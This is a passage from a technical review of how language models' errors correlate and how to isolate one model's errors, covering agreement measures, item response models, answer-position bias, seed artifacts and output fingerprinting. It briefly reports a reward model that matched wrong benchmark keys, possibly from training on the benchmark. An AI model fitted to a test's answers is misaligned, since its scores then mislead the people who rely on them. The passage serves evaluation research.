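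Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, fill both gaps with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. They needed it to study whether AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, favour models similar to themselves. CAPA keeps the form of κ but redefines both of its terms. Let $D$ be the set of questions, $O(x)$ the options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The observed agreement is

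$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

This is how often the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. Let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that they give to the right option. The expected agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

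The last factor is there because independent models that are both wrong needn't choose the same wrong option. CAPA assumes that such models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so with four options they match a third of the time. The final score is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}}$$

When a company doesn't disclose its model's probabilities, a tester can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. With these probabilities and only two options, CAPA reduces to κ.

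Suppose A and B answered four-option questions and only their final choices are known. The expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If they chose the same wrong option on all 60 shared failures, $\kappa_p$ is 0.57. If they did so on only 20, the number expected if they chose wrong options at random, $\kappa_p$ is 0.36. It stays well above zero because A and B are both right on 860 questions, 50 more than expected by chance. A CAPA score therefore combines a tendency to fail the same questions with a tendency to give the same wrong answers, and doesn't show how much each contributes.

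Because CAPA uses probabilities, confident models can score higher than less confident ones for reasons unrelated to their mistakes. For example, a model that gives one of two options a probability of 0.6 agrees with an exact copy of itself only 52% of the time by this definition. This matters for Goel and colleagues' best-known result, that more accurate models have higher CAPA scores. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models may also be more confident, but that can't be the whole explanation, because measures that ignore probabilities show the same trend.

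### Agreement when both models are wrong

A simpler measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer to the questions they both fail. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this from the published results of two leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, called Helm, by Stanford University. If models chose among the wrong options at random, two of them would match on a third of these questions on Helm, where every question has four options, and on 12.7% on Hugging Face, where most have ten.

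| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Expected rate of matching wrong answers | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average observed rate | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Pairs of models above the expected rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Change if both models have the same developer | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Change if both have the same architecture | +0.076 | no data |
| Change if both are more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.050 | +0.135 |

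The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The effects of developer and architecture are small compared with the overall rate of agreement, so choosing models from two companies reduces the overlap only slightly. On Helm, accuracy affects agreement much more than having the same developer does.

Some pairs gave nearly identical wrong answers. Two related Llama models, one of which also processes images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of their shared failures. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87% of theirs. Both had failed about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, so their wrong answers differed on only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Independent training would be very unlikely to produce such a match,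 so the measure can also reveal an unannounced relationship between models.

The random baseline makes the averages look more surprising than they are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two independent models that both fail the question will choose the same wrong option 54% of the time, not 33%. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, which is stronger for accurate models. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the true answer and the leaderboard will mark both wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for how tempting each wrong answer is or how hard each question is. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, find that allowing for difficulty sharply reduces the overlap in these data, although Goel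 and colleagues had judged the effect of difficulty slight.

### Newer models and better baselines

The leaderboard results come from older models, but newer models also make many of the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with five runs per question. For each pair of models, they compared every run of one with every run of the other and, when at least one was wrong, counted how often both gave the same wrong answer.

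Their baseline accounts for tempting wrong options by using the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. After this correction, average scores still ranged from about 0.09 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average depended on how similarly the two models wrote. Tempting options therefore explain only part of the overlap. But the baseline uses each model's overall error rate rather than the difficulty of each question, so hard questions can still raise the score.

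Tieman and Markou measured similarity in writing with a file compressor. When two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. They applied this to the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and adjusted for how often each character appears. Pairs of models whose answers had less in common made fewer of the same mistakes on the benchmarks. The relation was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but the prompts needed no answer key. A developer could use such a comparison to choose which models to test against, but would still need to run the test.

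Among the strongest models, the overlap can be much larger. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better, for 400 pairs of answers with a known preference. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68). For two equally accurate models, this correlation equals κ. The models made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Five smaller open models had an average correlation of 0.20 on the same pairs.

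The three large models come from different companies, but this hardly reduced the overlap in their errors. Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between the three versions of Gemini. Between a leading model and a small one, it was 0.07. Part of that difference is due to unequal accuracy, which limits how high the correlation can go, but with these accuracies the limit is still nearly 0.5. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for how hard each pair of answers was for the small models, and the correlation among the leading models stayed at about 0.47. This is some evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the correlation, but different pairs may be hard for large models.

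Correlated errors reduce the value of asking several models. If $n$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, averaging their results is only as informative as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. For the three leading models this comes to 1.4. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on a vote. When models failed one of its multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak models in the group can't explain this by themselves, because 15 independent models that were each only 70% accurate would reach about 95% by majority vote. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so hardly any question defeated them all, but a vote doesn't reveal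 which model to believe.

### Errors in numerical estimates

Right-or-wrong scoring hides the size and direction of a mistake. Questions with numerical answers show both, which makes it possible to check whether models err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1 and one a hundred times too low has an error of −2. For answer $k$ to question $j$, they split a model's error into three parts:

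$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's general tendency to guess high or low, $c_j$ is the additional error it repeats in every answer to question $j$, and $u_{jk}$ is the chance deviation of a single answer. For the median model, $c_j$ accounted for 90.6% of the variance in its errors. The chance deviations of separate answers from the same model were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.010 and +0.032), as expected if each answer is an independent sample.

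The average errors on each question, in contrast, were strongly correlated between different models, at 0.827. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate that figure, and methods that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67. The models also tended to overestimate quantities below about a million and underestimate larger ones. Removing this trend as well left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. The models therefore tend to err on the same questions and in the same direction, for reasons beyond this trend.

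Fortuna and Bertalanič could not identify those reasons. Models from the same family were hardly more alike than unrelated ones, at 0.833 compared with 0.825, which suggests that the cause isn't particular to one developer's training. The cause could be similar training text or something about the questions themselves. Mistakes in the answer key explain only a small part of the overlap. A search for questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the key flagged 29 of the 529, and removing them reduced the models' typical shared error by about 5%.

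Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because so little of the error is due to chance. If the answers had been unbiased on each question as well as independent, the reduction would have been 74–79%. Letting copies of a model see and revise one another's answers made their estimates converge but left the question-level error almost unchanged. Combining five different models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than the same models had in teams of their own copies, but it didn't clearly beat the best of the five. The largest model had 72 billion parameters and none used extended reasoning, so these figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

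### From a score to a list of errors

If two equally accurate models each give consistent results from run to run, a low κ between them suggests that each makes many errors that the other doesn't. But κ depends only on the four counts in the table. A fails 40 questions that B gets right, and κ would be 0.56 whether all 40 were about tax law or had nothing in common, so a developer who wants to fix A has to look at the questions.

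Even then, the 40 questions are only candidates for A's error signature. A may have failed some of them by chance, and a third model may also fail many of the rest. The result depends on which models are compared. Someone who compared text-unicorn only with palmyra-x-v3 would conclude that almost none of text-unicorn's errors were unique to it.

Averaging κ over many pairs can also hide the pattern. Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors that most models make from errors concentrated in a small group of models. Adding errors of the small-group kind to their data could lower the average correlation even as majority votes became less reliable. To find out which errors are specific to one model, a tester needs results from many models on each question and an estimate of how likely each model was to fail it.

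## Isolating the errors that belong to one model

Unrelated models can fail the same questions just because those questions are hard. Suppose a test has 800 easy items and 200 hard ones. Two models always pass the easy items and pass each hard item half the time, independently of each other. Both score 90%. They are both right on 850 items and both wrong on 50, so they agree on 90% of the test. The expected agreement at this accuracy is 82%, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

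One model's result on a hard item doesn't help predict the other's, even though their κ of 0.44 looks like substantial overlap. Two runs of the same model would also have a κ of 0.44, so these results don't distinguish the two models. To isolate the errors that belong to one model, a tester first has to work out which failures difficulty explains.

### Predicting each answer from ability and difficulty

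*Item response models* come from educational testing. They estimate an ability for every test-taker and a difficulty for every item from the same table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly is

$$p_{mi} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. More complex versions add a floor to the probability, because test-takers sometimes guess right, or a ceiling, because even the best sometimes fail.

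The formula assumes that once ability and difficulty are fixed, the models' answers are independent. It can therefore serve as a *null model*, a statistical description of what the results would look like if models erred independently. The *residual* is the difference between the actual result and the prediction:

$$R_{mi} = Y_{mi} - \hat p_{mi}$$

where $Y_{mi}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model of ability 1 takes an item with difficulty −1 and discrimination 1, the predicted probability of success is 0.88. A right answer leaves a residual of +0.12 and a wrong one leaves −0.88.

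A single residual of −0.88 means little, because a model with an 88% chance of passing each of 1,000 items should still fail about 120 of them. Rerunning the item shows whether the failure was due to chance. If the model fails it ten more times in a row, the original failure was almost certainly not due to chance.

The failure may still not be specific to that model, because a prediction of 0.88 could mean that every model of this ability fails the item on 12% of runs, or that 12% of such models fail it every time. To tell which, the tester also has to rerun the item on some comparison models of similar ability. If they nearly always pass and the model under test nearly always fails, the error is model-specific. If a few others also fail every time, the error may be shared by a family of related models.

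A list of such errors can be very long. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. A small Phi model got 3,253 right and a much larger DeepSeek model got 3,239, but only one of the two was right on 2,158 questions. The κ between these two models is about 0.24. A tester can't learn much from 2,158 separate differences, so they need to find what the questions with large residuals have in common.

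### Items that are unexpectedly hard for one group

Makers of school and university tests have a similar problem when they look for items that are unexpectedly hard for one group, such as girls or non-native speakers. An item shows *differential item functioning* if people of the same ability have different chances of passing it depending on their group. A lower average score in one group isn't enough to show this. In one standard procedure, the analyst sorts test-takers into bands by total score, compares the two groups' odds of passing the item within each band, and combines the results.

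A developer can substitute the model under test for one of the groups. A test-maker may drop a flagged item, but the developer keeps it as evidence about the model. Unlike a group of pupils, a model is a single test-taker however often it answers. Repeated runs give a precise failure rate for that model but no information about related models, so a claim about a whole family requires results from several members.

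Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used the method to find test items that become harder or easier in translation. They gave about 100 models translated versions of two benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of general knowledge. If all the models do worse in Swahili, the formula can't distinguish lower ability from harder items, because its prediction depends only on the difference $\theta_m - b_i$. Dhar and colleagues therefore chose *anchor items*, the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages, and used them to put each language on the same scale as English. They then tested whether each remaining item had shifted in difficulty, limiting the expected share of false alarms among flagged items to 5%. The shifts were concentrated in particular items rather than spread evenly across each language.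 Some of the mathematics problems had almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while others moved across nearly the whole range.

Anchors also help when testing a single model, because a weak spot lowers the model's estimated ability. Suppose a third of a test is about tax law, all items are equally hard, and a model passes 90% of the other items but none of the tax items. Its overall score is 60%, so the fit predicts a 60% chance of success on every item. The tax failures then have residuals of −0.6, and the model looks unexpectedly good at everything else. If the tester estimates its ability from the non-tax items alone, the tax residuals are −0.9, which reflects the full gap between its performance on tax law and on the rest of the test.

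A flagged item still needs interpretation. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to predict which of 42,180 school test items would function differently between groups, and looked for the words responsible. Many of these words came from minor topics the test was meant to cover, so they did not indicate a badly written question.

A large residual can also come from a wrong answer key. Strong models tend to fail such items more often than weak ones do. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to detect wrong keys in the results of 114 models on about 21,000 items. They fitted each item twice, assuming first that an extremely able model would always match the key and then that it never would, and ranked the items by how much better the second version fitted. Of the top 200 items, 95% were judged to have wrong keys.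 Most of these judgments came from GPT-5.4, which weighed the opinions of several strong models, so they could contain errors that strong models share.

The same analysis found an anomaly in one model that an accuracy score would have counted as success. Six of the 114 models were reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with the key on 78% of the items where the analysis had detected a wrong answer key, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have been trained on the benchmark's material, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

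### How the comparison models change the result

An item's difficulty is estimated from the models that happened to take the test. Jo and colleagues show how much the choice of models matters, using data from the HELM leaderboard (72 models and 14,042 questions) and the Hugging Face leaderboard (451 models and 11,994 questions). They asked whether models err alike more than they should, which they call monoculture.

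In their first experiment, they compared two null models, one that treated all items as equally difficult and one that let difficulty vary. Under each, they calculated the correlation between the residuals of every pair of AI models. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the second null model could also account for tempting wrong answers. With equal difficulty, the correlations were strongly positive, as in the earlier studies by Kim, Goel and their colleagues. When difficulty varied, the correlations were much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

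The second experiment kept the null model with varying difficulty and changed the comparison set. When Jo and colleagues fitted it only to OpenAI's models from Helm, the models' residuals seemed almost uncorrelated. Correlations among the OpenAI models appeared as models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues found the same pattern with 57 much simpler models trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The random forests looked independent until the fit included other kinds of model.

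Suppose ten models from one developer all fail the same 50 tax questions, and 30 equally able models from elsewhere pass them. If the tester fits the null model to the ten alone, it estimates that the 50 questions are nearly impossible, so it predicts every failure and the residuals are close to zero. If the tester includes all 40 models, the predicted chance of success is about 75%, and each failure leaves a residual of about −0.75. A comparison set full of a model's relatives can therefore hide its errors, while a set with no relatives can make an error shared by the whole family look unique to one model.

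A more flexible null model can also explain away dependence. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model of this kind can reproduce any pattern of agreement. For $m$ models there are $2^m$ possible patterns of right and wrong answers to an item. If the null model treats each pattern as a separate type of item, the type determines which models answer correctly, and no agreement is left to explain. Null models used in practice are less extreme but have a similar effect. When Jo and colleagues raised the number of separate abilities in the item response model from 1 to 64, the residual correlations moved towards zero on both leaderboards.

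A tester looking for one model's errors needs to decide in advance which differences to treat as ordinary. A null model that gives the AI model a separate ability for each subject will treat a general weakness in law as ordinary. This is useful if the weakness is already well known and the tester wants to find further errors within law, but not if the tester wants to know whether the AI model is worse at law than its other results suggest.

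Jo and colleagues give two possible explanations for the Helm results. The models may be almost independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that the estimated difficulties have absorbed the errors they share. A fit with two abilities was compatible with both explanations, because the models fell along a single line that closely followed their accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same fit produced two clusters, which matched the models' developers and families better than any specialisation by subject. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models do share some errors beyond what difficulty explains.

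This conclusion depends on the choice to leave ancestry out of the null model, which seems reasonable when the purpose is to measure how much models depend on a common source. Two careful analysts with different purposes can therefore get different amounts of overlap from the same table of results.

### Preferences for an answer letter or position

Even with a suitable null model and a varied comparison set, a pattern in the residuals may reflect the format of the questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models get right or wrong together, as would happen if the questions depended on the same missing knowledge. Ali tested 24 models from ten families on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Each model answered every question four times, with the options shifted one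 place each time so that the right answer appeared once at each letter.

Ali calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the models, then the *eigenvalues* of the resulting table. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation comes from one pattern of questions rising and falling together. The largest corresponded to overall skill. The second largest was 49.9 in the original option order, which was larger than 99% of the values in simulations that assumed only one skill and guessing.

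If missing knowledge caused this second pattern, each question should have kept its place in the pattern when the options moved. If a letter preference caused it, a question whose answer moved from B to C should have started to behave like the questions whose answer had previously been C. The results were clearly more consistent with a letter preference. In the three later orders, a question's place in the pattern had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.64 with the place expected from its answer's letter, and of −0.06 to 0.16 with its own earlier place.

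Much of the effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its answers in the original order. Without it, the second eigenvalue fell to 35.0, within the range that the simulations could produce. Removing any other single model left it at 47.1 or more. Llama-3.2-1B's tendency to choose "A" therefore created much of what looked like a knowledge gap across the whole group, but it wasn't the only cause, since some weaker structure remained without that model.

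Counting how often each model gave each letter is a much simpler check that would also have caught this model. It takes a few minutes and needs no null model. Only three of the 24 models gave the same letter in more than half of their answers, and all three were very small.

To remove the effect of guessing, Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model was right in all four orders. A model that guesses passes this test with a probability of at most $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256, whichever letters it favors. The remaining excess was just beyond the usual 5% threshold and depended on a few models. Of the 276 pairs, the two with the most similar residuals were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. Each pair consists of successive releases of nearly the same model, and removing one model from each pair made the excess disappear.

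These results don't rule out knowledge gaps that models share. In simulations where a second skill was half as strong as the first, Ali's test detected it only about a fifth of the time. The largest model had 22 billion parameters, and many of the follow-up analyses were chosen after seeing the data.

Luo and colleagues found similar effects in their larger data set. They added one term to the Rasch model:

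$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

Here $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is, and $z_m$ and $w_i$ are the positions of the model and the item on a two-dimensional map. A model does better than its ability predicts on items close to it and worse on distant ones. Items from the same task often split into separate regions by correct answer.

In one logic task with yes-or-no questions, a model called BgGPT was right on all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer was "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, had the opposite result on every question. Each scored about 50%, as a model would if it gave the same answer every time. Their κ is almost −1, but this isn't evidence of what either model knows about logic.

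Correcting for such preferences afterwards is riskier than changing how the test presents and scores the options. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model gained or lost from the way right answers were distributed, and removed that amount from its score. Phi fell from 396th to 814th among the 1,348 models, and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. In a separate experiment with 18 models and several ways of scoring, the correction made the ranking less like the one they got by hiding the letters and scoring the text of the options. For 17 of the models, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

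Moving the options along also can't distinguish a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for the first position, because "A" is still the first option after any such move, as *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out. To separate the two, the tester has to change the letters while leaving the options in place. When Luo and colleagues did this, the models kept the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in only 19%. Most of those choices therefore depended on the option's content or position rather than its letter.

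Newer models have weaker preferences for an answer's position, but some still have them. In tests of models that judge answers about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* found that the leading models had less position bias, but still had some. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, found almost no position preference in GPT-5.6 and a clear one in Anthropic's Sonnet. But reordering the options doesn't remove clues in their wording, and GPT-5.6 was the best at picking the right answer from the options alone.

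Removing a letter preference also doesn't make a model's answers stable. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), dividing out a model's estimated preference for each letter reduced its lean towards the letters it favoured, but reordering the options still changed its answer about as often as before. A tester should report the lean and the rate of changed answers separately.

### Shared seeds and prompts

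The software that runs a test can also create false patterns in a single model's results. Ali asked small models the same set of questions up to 100 times and checked whether groups of answers were right or wrong on the same passes. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes, so any such pattern must come from something else that the questions in a pass have in common.

Ali detected no such groups in twelve sets of runs where every answer had its own random seed. The groups appeared in all three sets where the answers in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the results on MMLU at temperature 1 for the two models that Ali tested both ways. An eigenvalue above the approximate limit in the last column is evidence of a real pattern.

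| Model and set-up | Largest eigenvalue | Limit expected from chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate seeds | 2.56 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same seed throughout each pass | 10.00 | 2.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, same examples throughout each pass | 4.77 | 3.86 |
| Llama-3-8B, separate seeds | 4.97 | 5.36 |
| Llama-3-8B, same examples throughout each pass | 11.31 | 6.89 |

The seed determines the random numbers used to draw each token. If every question in a pass has the same seed, a random number that tips the draw towards "B" does so on all of them. The model then tends to get questions whose answer is "B" right and the others wrong. These gains and losses cancel, so the total score for the pass looks normal. With shared examples, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters. Qwen2.5-7B didn't, but its results were still more alike on passes that had an example in common.

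Using the same seed for every item in a pass makes unrelated items look like a cluster, though it doesn't bias any single item's failure rate, because the seed changes from pass to pass. Reusing the same seed in every pass is worse, because the model will give nearly the same answers each time and its chance errors will look systematic.

The negative results for separate seeds don't rule out small faults. Ali's method is good at detecting faults that affect a whole test, but in simulations it usually missed a connected group of only nine questions.

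### What the choice of wrong answer adds

Right-or-wrong scoring throws away which wrong option a model chose. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted a model that predicts the choice itself, using the probabilities that 189 language models gave to each option on 31,554 items. It begins with a score for each option $k$ of item $i$ when model $j$ answers:

$$u_{jik} = s_j\left(a_{ik}\theta_j + c_{ik} + \delta_{jk}\right)$$

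The option's general appeal is $c_{ik}$, and $a_{ik}$ is how that appeal changes with the model's ability $\theta_j$. Some wrong options attract mainly weak models, while others attract models with partial knowledge of the answer. The other two terms describe the individual model. Its *sharpness*, $s_j$, is how strongly it concentrates probability on its most probable option, and $\delta_{jk}$ is its bias towards position $k$.

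When an item is too hard for a model, the model may fall back on a habitual guess. The full formula therefore mixes two sets of scores:

$$p_{jik} = \frac{\exp\left[(1-G_{ji})u_{jik} + G_{ji}\rho_{jk}\right]}{\sum_{k'}\exp\left[(1-G_{ji})u_{jik'} + G_{ji}\rho_{jk'}\right]}$$

The weight $G_{ji}$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the item becomes harder relative to the model's ability. The *fallback guess* is $\rho_{jk}$, the model's tendency to choose position $k$ when it can't determine the answer.

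Fei and colleagues hid a fifth of the results at a time and predicted them from the rest. Their model predicted the chosen option in 70.7% of cases, compared with 64.3% for the best model based only on right and wrong answers. The difference was smaller for predicting whether an answer was right, at 84.0% against 82.3%. Leaving out any one of sharpness, position preference or the fallback guess made little difference, but leaving out all three reduced the accuracy of predicting options to 65.7%. The terms apparently overlap in what they explain, so a tester shouldn't rely heavily on a single model's estimated value for one of them.

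A model's wrong choices also carry information about its ability. On average, knowing which option a model chose doubled the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the answers determine a model's ability. When Fei and colleagues ranked models using only the questions each model had failed, the ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the one based on all the information.

Option-level predictions help find model-specific errors because a model can fail an item that many models fail, but choose a wrong answer that few of them choose. Suppose 40% of models of a certain ability fail an item, and 95% of those choose option B. A model that repeatedly chooses D has the same right-or-wrong residual as other models that fail it, −0.6, so it doesn't stand out. But at most 2% of comparable models choose D, so its option-level residual for D is at least 0.98, which a tester would notice.

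The method has limits. It requires the probability of every option, which many companies don't disclose, and it measures the model's first choice without any reasoning. For a reasoning model, a tester can instead count its choices over many runs. The formula also assumes a single ability, so it treats a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in law as average at both. It applies only to questions with fixed options, and open-ended answers can be wrong in ways that nobody listed.

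### A procedure for finding model-specific errors

These results suggest a sequence of steps for a developer with a new model and a set of test questions.

1. Run every item at least twice, with a separate seed for each answer. If the prompt includes worked examples, keep them fixed or draw them separately for each answer.
2. In multiple-choice tests, rotate the options so that the right answer appears in every position, and count how often the model chooses each one. If it has a favourite, change the letters without moving the options to find out whether the preference is for the letter or the position.
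3. Choose comparison models from several developers, including some of about the same ability as the new one. Leave out near-duplicates. Land and Bikel, for example, allowed no two models whose results had a correlation of 0.8 or more. Keep the new model's predecessors and relatives for a separate comparison, which will show whether an error belongs to the whole family.
4. Fit the null model to the comparison models alone, so that the new model's failures don't affect the estimated difficulties. Estimate the new model's ability from items outside the suspected weak spot. Decide beforehand which differences the null model may explain, then repeat the analysis with a reasonable alternative and see which errors remain.
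5. Rerun the items with the largest residuals on both the new model and the comparison models, and check their answer keys by hand. Base the estimated failure rate only on these new runs. With 5,000 items and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 50 will look unusual by chance, and their first results will exaggerate the problem.
6. Look for what the remaining items have in common, and write new ones of the same kind.

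The last step requires the comparison models' results on the new questions too, because, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes, an item response model can't predict performance on items outside the fit. Suppose the first five steps point to tax law, and the developer writes 60 new tax questions. If comparison models of similar ability pass 80% of them, the new model should pass about 48, give or take three. A result of 33 would be strong evidence of a weakness in tax law that the comparison models don't have. If it passed 46, the original errors might still be real, but they would be specific to those original questions, not to tax law in general.

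## Recognising a model by its outputs

Models' writing differs consistently enough for software to identify which model produced a text. A *behavioural fingerprint* is a set of output statistics stable enough for that purpose. Fingerprints are easier to collect than error signatures because they don't require an answer key, but they may not be a reliable guide to a model's errors.

### Training a classifier

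To build a fingerprint, a researcher gives the same prompts to several known models and trains a classifier to predict which model wrote each answer. The researcher then tests the classifier on answers it didn't see in training. If all the models wrote alike, it would do no better than guessing.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify whether an answer came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They trained it on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time. To find out which features it relied on, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

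| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and other special characters removed | 95.1% |
| Word order shuffled as well | 88.9% |
| Letters shuffled instead of words | 39.1% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

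Shuffling the words destroys the grammar but keeps the word counts, so most of the information that identifies a model must be in which words it uses and how often. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50% accuracy.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that the answers also differ in meaning between models. Kriegmair and Wulff think the same study mainly shows differences in surface style, comparable to a person's habit of ticking extreme boxes on a questionnaire. The paraphrases don't show which interpretation is right, because a paraphrase may keep the original's length, layout and order of points.

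Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed more of these clues in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They trained a simpler classifier on only about 640 answers from each of eight models, one per model family, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. It identified the model behind 81.4% of the original answers and 71.9% of the full paraphrases. When they also cut the beginning and end of each paraphrase and removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy was still 55.9%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The models therefore differ in something beyond stock phrases and layout, though it may be only which points they include.

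The task affects accuracy as much as the editing does. On original answers to a new set of prompts, accuracy was 95% for arguments and advice, but 36% for rewriting a given text and 39% for combining several sources. In the last two tasks, the prompt supplies most of the content, so the model's habits have less effect on the output.

These classifiers also have to choose from a fixed list of models. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT.

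### Asking for a single word

Short answers can be enough to fingerprint a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten requests for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour, a city or the result of a coin flip. Each request came in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 combinations. Bruckner ran each combination 30 times per model at temperature 1, or 15 times if the model was expensive.

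Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favour different answers. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

To compare two models, Bruckner calculates the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between their answers to each request and averages the results. If the answers have distributions $p$ and $q$, the divergence is

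$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

where $H$ is entropy, measured in bits. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. Suppose one model always answers "heads" and the other answers "heads" half the time. The average distribution is 75% heads, which has an entropy of 0.81, and the two entropies average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.31.

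The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.14, compared with 0.46 between different models. A tester can therefore check whether a service runs the model it advertises by comparing its answers with those from a trusted copy and accepting the service if the distance is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more genuine models. The *equal error rate*, measured at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common, was 10.6% with eight combinations (about 120 queries), 9.5% with 16 (240 queries) and 7.3% with all 40. Collecting the data cost an average of 21 cents per model.

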